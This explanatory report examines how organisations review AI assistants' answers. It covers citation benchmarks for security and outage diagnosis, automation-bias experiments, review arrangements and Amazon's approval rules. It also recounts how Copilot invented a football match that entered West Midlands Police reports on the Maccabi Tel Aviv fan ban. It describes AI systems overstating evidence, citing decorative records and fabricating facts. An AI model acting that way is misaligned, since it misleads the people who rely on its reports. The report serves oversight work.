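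GPT-6 Astra found 76 actions that it did not adequately cite, and for about 80% of them it cited none of the relevant records. A reviewer who only follows citations will not discover these actions, so someone also has to look through the tool results for evidence that the report never used. In cases with at least three actions to establish, none of GPT-6 Astra's reports supported every action.

Claims that depend on linked records need the most attention. The models' citations supported 42.8% of actions when one record was enough, compared with 11.6% when an action needed two complementary records. Filtering by a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for checking the evidence. Removing claims with a stated confidence below 0.9 kept 99.3% of GPT-6 Astra's supported actions but only 46.4% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

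The exact percentages may not carry over to a real security team, because the logs are simulated and the benchmark recognises only combinations of evidence that the researchers registered in advance.

### Why a stable total can hide different findings

Organisations often lack the logs investigators want. For each condition, the table gives the share of all attack actions that an investigator could still establish from the logs. It then gives GPT-6 Astra's results as shares of the actions it had a chance to establish. The conditions cover partly different attacks, so small differences in the last two columns mean little.

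| Logging condition | Logs could establish | GPT-6 Astra found enough evidence | GPT-6 Astra cited enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs | 97.3% | 80.3% | 50.8% |
| Endpoint-only: records from the computers themselves | 85.3% | 79.5% | 56.8% |
| Network-only: records of traffic between computers | 37.3% | 77.8% | 55.6% |
| Short retention: the last four to eight hours | 65.3% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Sampling: about half the groups of network records | 94.7% | 74.2% | 38.7% |
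| Targeted deletion: removes the evidence for one action | 85.3% | 79.2% | 56.3% |
| Harmless deletion: removes the same number of unrelated records | 97.3% | 71.8% | 38.5% |

With network-only logs, GPT-6 Astra cited enough evidence for 55.6% of the attackers' actions that it could have established, a higher share than with full logs. But it could have established little more than a third of the attackers' actions from network logs alone. A supplier that reports only the first figure, citation coverage, could make a badly monitored network look well investigated.

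Wang and colleagues also compared full and endpoint-only logs on the same actions, limited to those that both sets of logs could establish. This gave 451 pairs of a model and an action. Citation coverage fell from 27.5% to 25.9%, a drop of just 1.6 percentage points, but the findings behind it changed much more:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Supported with both sets of logs | 80 |
| Supported only with full logs | 44 |
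| Supported only with endpoint-only logs | 37 |
| Supported with neither | 290 |

Of the 124 pairs supported with full logs, 44 (35.5%) lost their support, but 37 others gained it, so the total fell only to 117. A manager who tracks the total would conclude that little had changed, even though an analyst deciding which computers to clean could be working from a rather different list. In 12 of the 44 losses, the assistant had retrieved enough evidence the second time but did not cite it.

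Much of the 35.5% turnover could be ordinary variation rather than an effect of missing logs, because an assistant can search differently each time it runs. In the harmless-deletion condition, where the removed records were unrelated to the attack, 21 of 81 supported pairs (about 26%) still lost their support. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison covers a different set of actions and the study does not measure how much results vary between identical runs.

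Anyone testing a change should compare individual findings as well as totals. In the shop's test of its new system prompt, the number of correct answers to neutral questions fell from 66 to 65 out of 90. The new prompt could have lost one correct answer, or lost 15 and gained 14. The monitoring lead needs to know which, particularly if all 15 concern payments.

### How often assistants find the right cause

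Assistants have become much better at diagnosing software failures. In January 2025, Microsoft's *OpenRCA* tested models on 335 failures with more than 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. The best system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, diagnosed 11.34% of the failures correctly.

In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), Bi, Zhang and colleagues tested much newer models on 90 failures drawn from eight collections, including OpenRCA and its successor. They compared simple set-ups, in which the model decides how to investigate, with published assistants that follow partly fixed procedures. On three mid-priced models, the simple set-ups named a true root cause first in 65% to 77% of cases, against 16% to 53% for the published assistants. On the stronger group of models, including GPT-6 Astra, the simple set-ups reached 74% to 87%.

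These scores can't be compared directly with the 11.34%, because the original OpenRCA tasks could also require the reason and start time of a failure, while Bi and colleagues scored only the faulty component. Even so, a good current assistant will often be right about failures like those in the test.

The fixed procedures did worse partly because they could skip the decisive evidence. In one case, log messages about refused connections to an inventory service rose from 43 before the failure to 609 during it. A model that received those messages correctly named the inventory service. One of the published assistants never reads the logs if the procedure it selects has no step for them. Letting a model reason for longer changed accuracy by only a few percentage points and took up to seven times as long. An engineer who doubts an answer may therefore gain more from opening another log than from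 telling the assistant to reason for longer.

The shop's outage would not have qualified for this test. Bi and colleagues excluded failures whose faulty component was missing from the data, and the shop's assistant had no data from the gateway. They also excluded failures with several faults or no visible evidence. These exclusions make the scoring fair, but the 87% describes accuracy only when the evidence is available.

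Many test cases may also be too easy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that the faulty service also had the most prominent symptom in most test cases in existing collections. At the shop, the errors appeared in checkout, but the fault was in the gateway.

Measured accuracy also depends heavily on the definition of "correct". In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 500 failures. On average, the models identified at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases, connected a correct service to the symptom through a verified chain of causes in 61.5%, and identified the exact set of root causes in only 20.7%. A buyer who sees a single accuracy figure should ask which of these definitions it is closest to.

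In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 often named the right cause on incomplete evidence. They report a best accuracy of 78% on one test system and 68% on the other. When they kept the model the same and changed the software around it, accuracy stayed similar, but the share of investigations with complete evidence differed substantially. An organisation therefore can't use an accuracy score to judge how well an assistant supports its answers.

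*DataTrace* (2026) calls correct answers reached without the necessary evidence "lucky guesses". It cites similar results for assistants that write code, where 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests, depending on the model, reached a correct fix through chaotic or unverified steps. The engineer might be happy with a lucky guess that ends an outage, but she could not justify acting on it and would have little reason to trust the next answer.

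### Testing whether a citation matters

An assistant can also cite a real, relevant record that had no effect on its conclusion. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) call such references "decorative citations" in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, which studies how a model could sort a bank's money-laundering alerts into those to dismiss, monitor or escalate to an investigator.

One system gives an AI model a small bundle of labelled evidence, such as transactions, customer details and bank policies. The model must cite an item from the bundle in every paragraph and list contradicting or missing evidence separately. Ordinary software then rejects citations to items that don't exist and amounts that don't match the evidence. Finally, the system removes a key item or changes a fact and runs the model again to see whether the decision and explanation change as they should.

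| Measure | Model alone | With evidence bundle | With evidence bundle and change tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that refer to an item in the bundle | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited items contain the facts mentioned | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Appropriate response when a key item is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Escalated alerts that were truly suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |

In a test by Torres and colleagues, the full system cited real evidence 98% of the time, yet 47% of the alerts it escalated were false alarms, compared with 82% for simple rules. It also missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts. A manager who heard only about the 98% could easily mistake it for accuracy. The test used synthetic bank data and unnamed models, so a bank would have to repeat it on its own past alerts.

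The shop can try the removal test after the outage. The monitoring lead gives the assistant the saved tool results without call 13, the search of past incidents. If the assistant no longer recommends a rollback, those incidents probably influenced its answer. If it gives the same answer, the incidents may have had no influence, or the remaining evidence may have been enough without them. The monitoring lead should run both versions several times.

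### What a citation cannot prove

A record can be genuine and relevant and still not support the claim. Wang and colleagues give several examples from *APTInvestBench*:

| What the records established | What the report claimed |
|---|---|
| Two network connections about 75 minutes apart | The program made contact every ten minutes |
| Somebody created a scheduled task | The task later ran, or survived a restart |
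| Somebody used a local command to contact an internal address | An attacker tricked a server into making the request |

Software can confirm that each of these records exists. A person who knows the system has to judge whether the record supports the whole claim, and even then the answer may be unclear. The researchers checked 56 reports for a selected attack action, and only 17 mentioned it. Five of those added an unsupported detail, four had no further mismatch, and the reviewers could not settle the other eight. All 56 reports came from one model, MiniMax-M3, so these results are weak evidence of how often other models overstate their evidence.

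The main *APTInvestBench* score pools the citations from all the attack actions in a report, so a record can earn credit even if the assistant attached it to the wrong claim. A record's presence in the tool results also doesn't show that the model used it, because some results contain only a shortened preview. The reviewer should therefore check each claim against its own citations instead of relying on a total score.

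Claims that something did not happen are especially hard to support. If the assistant had written "no sign of a payment problem" and cited an empty search, the search would support that claim only if it covered the whole outage and a source that would have recorded the problem. An empty search of the web server log, for example, would not rule out a problem with the gateway's certificate.

GPT-5.6 Sol handled this well in one *APTInvestBench* case. Its searches for two of the alerts returned nothing because the case had only network logs, with no records from the computers themselves. In its report, it did not infer what had happened on those computers, and it listed possible data theft as a hypothesis, not a finding. The shop can require the same care from its assistant. For every "nothing found", the assistant should report which source it searched, for what period, and whether that source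 would have recorded the problem.

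## Choosing who reviews, how much and when

The shop's assistant runs about 200 investigations a day. Suppose people act on 40 of them, and a colleague needs 15 minutes to check each answer against its records. Reviewing all 40 would take ten hours, more than one person's working day, and many reviews would be needed at once because outages come in bunches. The head of operations therefore has to decide which answers get a review, who does it, and whether it happens before anyone acts.

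Suppose 2% of the answers are wrong and a reviewer notices 60% of the wrong ones. Ten hours of reviewing a day would then catch about one error every two days, or one per roughly 21 hours of reviewing. That is little time to spend catching an error that would have stopped a family's benefits, but far too much for one that would have sent an engineer to the wrong chart.

### Six ways to arrange a review

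| Review model | Cost | Errors it tends to catch | Errors it tends to miss | Who answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The asker checks | A few minutes, with no waiting | Claims that the records contradict, unread sources | Anything that fits what she already believes | The asker, for the check and the action |
| A second person approves before action | 15 minutes, plus waiting | Rash actions, the asker's fixed ideas | Whatever the summary omits, if the approver reads only that | The approver for the check, the asker for the action |
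| Review depends on how serious and reversible the action is | 15 minutes or more for each answer that qualifies | Errors that would do the most harm | Errors in cases that somebody rated too low | Whoever set the levels, for what goes unreviewed; the reviewer for the rest |
| Sampling afterwards | An hour a day for four answers | Faults that keep coming back | Rare faults, and harm already done | The sampler for reporting faults, the configurer for fixing them |
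| A second investigation by someone who has not seen the answer | 45 minutes or more | Errors caused by a leading question or an early theory | Causes that neither investigator's data contains | The second investigator for their own finding, and a named person for settling disagreements |
| A first check by another model | Seconds, and a small fee | Citations and figures that don't match the records | Mistakes that both models tend to make | The configurer, for what the checking model looks for |

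However the review is arranged, the person who acts remains accountable for the action. The reviewer is accountable for the check, and the organisation should record what the check covered. Otherwise the engineer and her reviewer may each assume that the other opened the logs.

During an outage, customers can't pay while the engineer waits for approval to act. The mistaken rollback made the shop's outage 47 minutes longer. A 15-minute review that catches 60% of wrong answers would save an average of 28 minutes when the answer is wrong, but it would add 15 minutes every time. It would shorten outages overall only if more than 53% of the answers were wrong, and an assistant with that error rate shouldn't be kept in use.

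A three-minute check that catches only 30% of wrong answers breaks even when 21% of answers are wrong. In the tests by Bi and colleagues described earlier, simple set-ups using the stronger models named a wrong cause first in 13% to 26% of cases, so even the short check may or may not be worthwhile. The calculation changes when an action could destroy data, because that would be worse than 15 minutes of lost sales.

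Sometimes a technical test is quicker than asking a reviewer. Bilal and colleagues describe sending an agent's changes through a "canary rollout", which applies a change to a small part of the system first. The engineer could roll back the release on a single checkout server. If that server kept failing at the same rate as the others, the release would be an unlikely cause, and she would know within minutes without waking anybody.

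A second investigation is useful only if the investigator starts afresh. The colleague should get the symptom and the time, but not the first answer or the original question, because "Did the release cause this?" would reveal the engineer's theory. He should also use different tools where he can, because the same assistant still can't read the payment gateway's logs, even if he asks it a better question.

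A checking model can compare each claim with its cited record and send weak answers back before a person spends time on them. It should not decide alone which answers can skip human review, unless whoever configures it is prepared to take responsibility for the ones it lets through. A "passed" label could also make the human reviewer less careful. One remedy is to hide the model's result until the reviewer has recorded a judgement.

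### What people do with wrong advice

Psychologists studied over-reliance on machines long before language models. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students steer a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, even though they had been told that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid could be wrong.

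An engineer at the shop could make either error. She might never think of the gateway because the summary doesn't mention it, just as the students missed events that weren't announced. Or she might roll back the release despite the 22-minute gap before the errors rose, following an instruction that her instruments contradict.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84. The students also thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so blind faith doesn't explain their mistakes. They estimated that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

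Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked as 48 pairs and 48 individuals. Some were told they had to verify the aid's directives, and half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. Neither these measures nor having a second person made a statistically significant difference to either kind of error.

Explaining the two errors and how to prevent them did help. Students with this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 for those with ordinary training. But it didn't help them notice events that the aid failed to announce. A banner that tells engineers to "verify AI output" is therefore unlikely to achieve much. Showing them the assistant's past mistakes is more likely to help, but it probably won't make them notice a missing source. This is another reason for software to list unread sources.

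The result for pairs needs careful interpretation because the second student had 75 multiplication problems to do while watching the same screen as the first. The second student was more like a second on-call engineer with his own alerts than a reviewer with nothing to do but examine the evidence.

### Whether being accountable makes people check

If people rely on machines partly because they feel the machine has taken over the job, holding them accountable for the result should help. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this on a similar simulated flight task. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds.

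*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* found something similar with 52 students identifying targets in a simulated battle. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time. Among students who were accountable for their performance, the difference disappeared.

Results for professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this by looking back through the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

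One explanation for the difference is that pilots already answer for their flights, so an experimenter's demand for accountability adds little. Engineers and caseworkers are probably more like the pilots than like students earning course credit, so a memo declaring every reviewer "accountable" may change nothing.

What people are held accountable for could matter more. An on-call team whose bonus depends on minutes to recovery has a reason to accept the first plausible answer. The shop could judge its engineers partly on whether they had evidence for what they did, even when a guess turned out to be right.

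Recent experiments with professionals show that expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT.

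One group of physicians received AI advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that received unaltered advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the misled physicians would have done better alone.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved performance overall, but wrong advice led experts to abandon initially correct estimates at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

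All of these experiments were short. Bilal and colleagues surveyed AI in network and IT operations up to August 2026 and found no long-term study of operators working with such agents. Published evidence therefore doesn't show whether an engineer who checks carefully in her first month with an assistant still does so after a year of mostly correct answers, and an organisation has to measure this in its own staff.

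### Two reviewers and one summary

A manager who learns that a reviewer misses 40% of errors may want to add a second reviewer. If the second also misses 40%, and the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, together they miss 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4), an improvement that would justify another 15 minutes of review.

Two reviewers are independent if an error the first missed is no harder than usual for the second to spot. This is doubtful when both read the same summary. At the shop, the summary did not mention the payment gateway, so it would not have prompted either reader to think of it. Suppose the first reviewer misses 40% of errors and the second catches only a fifth of those. Together they still miss 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of errors.

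People may also put in less effort when someone else shares the job. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as when they worked alone.

The shop can make its reviewers more independent by giving them different material. One could read the answer and its citations while the other starts from the list of unread sources and the raw error messages. Neither should see the other's verdict before reaching their own, because a senior colleague's approval gives a reviewer a reason to stop looking.

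### What a sample can find

Sampling afterwards can't undo a bad rollback, but it can show how often the assistant is wrong. The chance that a random sample of *n* answers includes at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the share of answers that are wrong. If 2% are wrong, a sample of 149 gives:

```
1 − 0.98^149 = 0.951
```

The sample has a 95% chance of including an error. Reviewing it takes a little over 37 hours at 15 minutes per answer. A shop that reviews four answers a day needs about 37 working days to finish. During that time, people will have acted on nearly 1,500 answers, about 30 of them wrong.

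A reviewer can miss an error that is in the sample. If the reviewer misses 40% of errors, only 1.2% of the answers contain an error that the reviewer would notice. The chance of finding an error among 149 answers then falls to 83%, and it takes 249 answers to get back to 95%. A manager who reads "149 checked, no errors found" should therefore ask what share of errors the reviewer usually misses.

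An error rate of 2% may also be optimistic. The best set-up that Bi and colleagues tested was wrong 13% of the time. At that rate, a sample of 22 answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one error, so a new assistant's first week of samples can be quite informative.

The sample must be random. If staff choose which answers to send for review, they will mostly send those that already look odd, and a fluent wrong answer will rarely reach the reviewer. The shop should also sample separately from answers in which the assistant found nothing. Practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues said they worry less about false alarms and more about missed attacks as they hand more work to language models. Someone annoyed by a false alarm may complain, but nobody will complain about an alert that the assistant wrongly dismisses until the attacker does something visible.

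### Levels of review at the shop

The shop can combine these models by asking how much harm an action would do if the answer were wrong, and how easily someone could reverse it:

| Level | Example | Review | Answers a day | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little harm, easy to reverse | Choosing which service to examine next | The asker checks; a colleague samples four a day afterwards | 30 | 1 hour |
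| Costly but reversible | Rolling back a release | A second engineer opens the evidence while the first tests the rollback on one server | 8 | 2 hours |
| Serious and hard to reverse | Deleting data, or telling customers that no attacker got in | A second investigation by someone who has not seen the answer, before anyone acts | 2 | 1.5 hours |

This takes four and a half hours a day instead of ten. Reviewers catch no more errors per hour than before unless errors are more common in the upper levels, but the errors they catch would do more harm.

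The level of review should depend on the action rather than on the assistant's stated confidence, which is a poor guide to whether it is right. The engineer who wants to act should not be able to lower that level by herself. If no reviewer answers within, say, five minutes during an outage, the rules may need to let her roll back anyway, provided she records why. This exception should not apply to deleting data.

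Closing a security alert is the hardest action to assign to a review level. It changes nothing and anyone can reopen the alert, but a thief may have copied the customer database by the time somebody does. Most of the practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting and analysing attacks, but valued them for repetitive work such as writing reports. A security team that lets an assistant recommend closing alerts should put those involving valuable systems in the top review level and review a sample of the others.

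The head of operations is accountable for the boundaries between these levels of review. If a wrong answer from the lowest level causes serious harm, the asker must explain what she did, but the head of operations should explain why nobody else reviewed it.

### Amazon's new approvals

Amazon tightened its reviews twice in early 2026. After the Cost Explorer outage, it announced "mandatory peer review for production access". TechTarget reports that AWS's own Kiro users had not always had a colleague review the tool's output.

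The phrase leaves room for a fairly weak check, because a colleague can approve access without approving any particular change. A colleague who agrees in the morning that an engineer may use a powerful role doesn't know what an AI tool will do with that role in the afternoon. The colleague can answer for whether the engineer needed the access, but hardly for the deletion of an environment.

The retail business then had its own series of outages, including the incident with the outdated wiki. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *'Proceed with caution'* that the Financial Times reported Amazon would require more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The plan reportedly came from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's technology. Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the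 Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* dates Amazon's public denial to 11 March, three weeks after its statement about Cost Explorer.

The 90-day programme that NDTV describes, citing Business Insider, is broader. It covered about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two reviews, record each change in an internal approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called these temporary measures "controlled friction" and promised longer-lasting safeguards, some based on fixed rules and others using AI agents.

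As reported, the disputed sign-off rule would require a review based on the use of AI and the engineer's rank, while the 90-day programme required one based on the system's importance. Given the facts of the outages, the system's importance looks like the better trigger.

Amazon says that AI had written none of the code involved. An engineer who reads bad advice from an AI tool and then makes the change by hand may not think of it as AI-assisted, so a rule that depends on that label could miss the kind of incident Amazon confirmed. The outage on 5 March came after somebody deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. Any rule about reviewers needs software that blocks unapproved changes, or people will ignore the rule when they are in a hurry.

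Requiring seniors to sign off also concentrates the work on them. A senior engineer with ten juniors who each make four AI-assisted changes a day would have 40 reviews to do, which would take ten hours at 15 minutes each. The engineer would have to refuse some changes, delay them or approve them unread. A manager who introduces such a rule without freeing up time for the reviews should be as accountable for unread approvals as the engineer who gives them.

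Amazon's statements and these press reports give no results, such as how many changes the reviewers rejected, how long releases took, or whether serious incidents became rarer. A drop in outages after March would not show that the change in reviewers helped, because the programme changed the number of reviewers, the paperwork and the automated checks at the same time.

### The argument that human oversight makes things worse

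In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone means well. He examines 41 policies, many of which let a government body use an algorithm for important decisions as long as a person oversees it.

Green first cites evidence that people are bad at this kind of oversight. They struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and they often defer to it or override it in the wrong cases. He then argues that if the oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safe. The agency can keep using a tool that it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon, and the front-line worker takes the blame when the tool fails.

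Suppose the benefits office learns that its assistant misreads statements from one bank and reports income that claimants never had. The office could stop using the assistant for those claimants. Or it could add a line to its procedure that says "a caseworker reviews every finding", which costs less and sounds responsible. Caseworkers would then be responsible for an error the office already knew about.

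The best reply is that imperfect oversight may still prevent much harm. If caseworkers catch 60% of the false findings, more than half of the claimants who would have lost money will keep it. Their rejections also give the office a list of the assistant's mistakes, which it can use to find the misread statements. Without a human check, the office would catch fewer errors and learn about them later, mostly from claimants with the energy to appeal.

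This reply depends on the 60% figure, which an office can't claim if it has never measured its reviewers. Green anticipates much of the reply, because he doesn't propose simply removing people. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm.

He is right that an office adding a human check should have to prove the check works. It should say in advance how many errors the check must catch, and at what point it will stop using the assistant. His case is weaker for the online shop, where a wrong answer costs sales but doesn't leave anyone unable to pay the rent. The shop's head of operations can reasonably start with a modest check and improve it.

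Green also warns against blaming every failure of review on the reviewer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looks at the user, the technical design and the organisation in turn. Even a conscientious reviewer will miss errors if they have only three minutes and a summary, with no access to the logs.

### Signs of an empty review

The audit trail can show whether reviews are taking place in more than name:

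| Sign | Why it matters | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals within seconds | Nobody reads 14 tool results in eight seconds | The reviewer had followed the investigation from the start |
| No rejections | The assistant is probably wrong some of the time | The reviewer sees few answers, or colleagues fix problems before asking for approval |
| No opened evidence | The reviewer saw only the summary | The reviewer checked the same facts on a dashboard |

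Any of these can happen honestly on one night, so the shop should look at a few months. It can also calculate how suspicious a run of approvals is. If 13% of answers are wrong, the chance that 50 in a row are all correct is about one in 1,000, so a reviewer who has approved 50 in a row has almost certainly let errors through. If only 2% are wrong, the chance is 36%, so the same record is weak evidence of missed errors.

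Managers should avoid turning these signs into targets. A reviewer who must reject one answer in 20 will find one to reject even if all 20 are sound, and a reviewer who must open three records will open them without reading them.

Planting errors is a better test. The monitoring lead takes 20 past investigations whose causes are known, writes a wrong answer for each, and mixes them into the sample that colleagues review afterwards. The reviewers know that some answers are planted, but not which ones. Nobody should plant errors during a live outage. Some of the planted answers should leave out an important source, because a reviewer who spots a misquoted number may still not notice that a source is missing.

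The test takes five hours of reviewing. If the reviewers catch 12 of the 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Repeating the test every few months would narrow that range and show whether the reviewers are becoming less careful.

The results should go to the head of operations as a figure for the team. If most of the errors the reviewers overlooked were missing sources, the monitoring lead can change what the reviewers see and test them again. If the reviewers caught nearly every error in the test but approve real answers in eight seconds, they probably know how to review but don't have the time.

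## Working out what went wrong and who answers for it

Even careful reviewers miss some wrong answers, and people act on them. Someone then has to find out how the mistake happened. It is tempting to start by asking whose fault it was, but that makes everyone guarded before anybody knows the facts. A better order is:

1. Preserve the records, including emails, handwritten notes and the history of any other AI tool that people used.
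2. Build a timeline, with a record behind each entry.
3. Find the first false claim, and list every document that repeats it.
4. Test which changes would have led to a different outcome.
5. Apportion responsibility for the choices that mattered.
6. Correct the decision and the records.
7. Tell the people affected.

An organization should correct an error without waiting to agree on who was responsible. If a benefits office stopped a claimant's payments because its assistant misread a bank statement, it should restart them the day it learns of the mistake.

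### Starting with the checkout outage

At the online shop, the head of operations can preserve most of the records by suspending deletion and exporting the audit trail. The engineer and the monitoring lead should each write down what they remember before reading the audit trail, because it may change their memories. They should also say whether they asked any other chatbot about the errors, since the shop's audit trail would not show that.

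In the timeline from the trail, the first false claim is the assistant's statement at 02:17 that the release was the most likely cause. The guide it had retrieved was not exactly false, since a rollback may have been the right response to the outage the guide's author had in mind.

The head of operations considers one change at a time to see which would have altered the outcome. If the assistant had been able to read the gateway's connection log, it would probably have found the expired certificate. If the engineer had asked an open question, the assistant still could not have read that log. A second engineer who read only the summary would probably have approved the rollback. The assistant's lack of access to the log therefore mattered most.

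This test can mislead when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose the guide and the engineer's question would each have led the model to blame the release without the other. Removing one leaves the answer unchanged, so someone who tests them separately will conclude that neither mattered. The monitoring lead should also remove both together.

The correction has to go into the records that the assistant will search next time. On the night of the outage, the assistant found two past incidents that a rollback had fixed. If somebody closes this incident with the note "rolled back release 4.18", the next search may turn it up as a third example of a rollback fixing the problem.

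### The match that nobody played

On 6 November 2025, the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with no Maccabi fans in attendance. A Safety Advisory Group run by Birmingham City Council had advised Aston Villa not to give them tickets, which was the outcome West Midlands Police preferred. A police report to the group mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. The false information came from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

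Two official inquiries reconstructed the events. As chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke (2026) gave his preliminary views in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the home secretary dated 14 January. The Home Affairs Committee, a group of MPs, published its report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), in February. Craig Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, supplied some of the dates in a letter to the committee.

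British police divide command of an operation into three levels. A gold commander sets the strategy, a silver commander turns it into a plan, and bronze commanders run parts of it, such as intelligence.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September | The intelligence manager searches Copilot for Maccabi's last match in the UK; the silver commander receives the result by email | Guildford |
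| 17 September | The intelligence manager briefs the first gold meeting on the invented match | Guildford |
| 1 October | The force holds a video meeting with Dutch police about disorder at Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024 | Cooke |
| 7 October | The silver commander briefs the advisory group, without material inaccuracy | Cooke |
| 8 October | The gold commander recommends that the group review the attendance of away fans | Home Affairs Committee |
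| 9 October | The group's chair asks the police for a clearer rationale | Home Affairs Committee |
| 10 October | The gold commander replies with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam | Cooke |
| 16 October | The group advises the club to give away fans no tickets | Cooke |
| 24 October | The group considers the risk afresh, using a police report that includes the invented match | Cooke |

The invented match was in police documents and briefings for seven weeks before it reached the group. Anyone who received it could have looked it up in a public list of fixtures.

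The conversation with the Dutch police is much harder to reconstruct. Nobody recorded the meeting. According to Guildford, a chief inspector took handwritten notes and briefed the silver commander the same day. On 9 October he turned the notes into an email, and he did not keep the originals.

Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said, because the documents and the participants' accounts varied. The Dutch police may have said more than they later acknowledged, the chief inspector may have misunderstood them, or somebody may have added details afterwards. The original notes might have narrowed this down. An email written eight days later, after the force had asked the group to review away fans' attendance, is much weaker evidence. The Copilot search was easier to trace than the conversation because somebody had emailed the result at the time.

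Some of the material in the 24 October report had also bypassed the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and the bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing it. The group's chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight" that the group might place on it, but Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on.

The force needed somebody to check each claim against its original source, whoever had supplied it. Sending everything through the intelligence unit would not have been enough because, by Guildford's account, the invented match came from the intelligence manager.

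### What the false claims changed

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October:

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham, on 9 November 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch police gave a figure of 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
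| More than 200 fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans apparently set out to target Muslim communities | Fans had targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| Those fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned a single assault on one driver |
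| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone had thrown a Maccabi supporter into a canal, apparently a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer had lost some hearing |

He connected only the first of these to AI. An interviewee from the force told his inspectors that it was "an AI hallucination". Some of the others look like ordinary human mistakes. Guildford, for example, told MPs that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption".

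The invented match cannot have persuaded the advisory group on 16 October, because it was not in the briefings until 24 October. It had been in police planning since September, so it might have influenced what the force recommended. But the sentence in the report gives only a previous opponent and a date, with no mention of disorder. The force's view of events in Amsterdam was far more important, and the committee calls it the "tipping point".

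The committee had seen confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, a point Cooke's letter had not covered. The gold commander's letter of 10 October included some information from an AI search, so AI-generated material reached the group's chair six days before the first decision.

This makes it more likely, but not certain, that AI contributed to the ban. The committee did not list which claims came from Copilot or say when somebody made the query. Even the letter of 10 October mixed material from different sources. Its figure of 2,000 Dutch officers was similar to one the force had recorded from its meeting with the Dutch police.

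The date of the query matters a great deal. If somebody consulted Copilot before the force turned against admitting away fans, the answer could have helped change its position. If they asked afterwards, the force was probably looking for support for a view it already held. Both inquiries found confirmation bias, and the committee concluded that the force had selected evidence partly to justify the ban.

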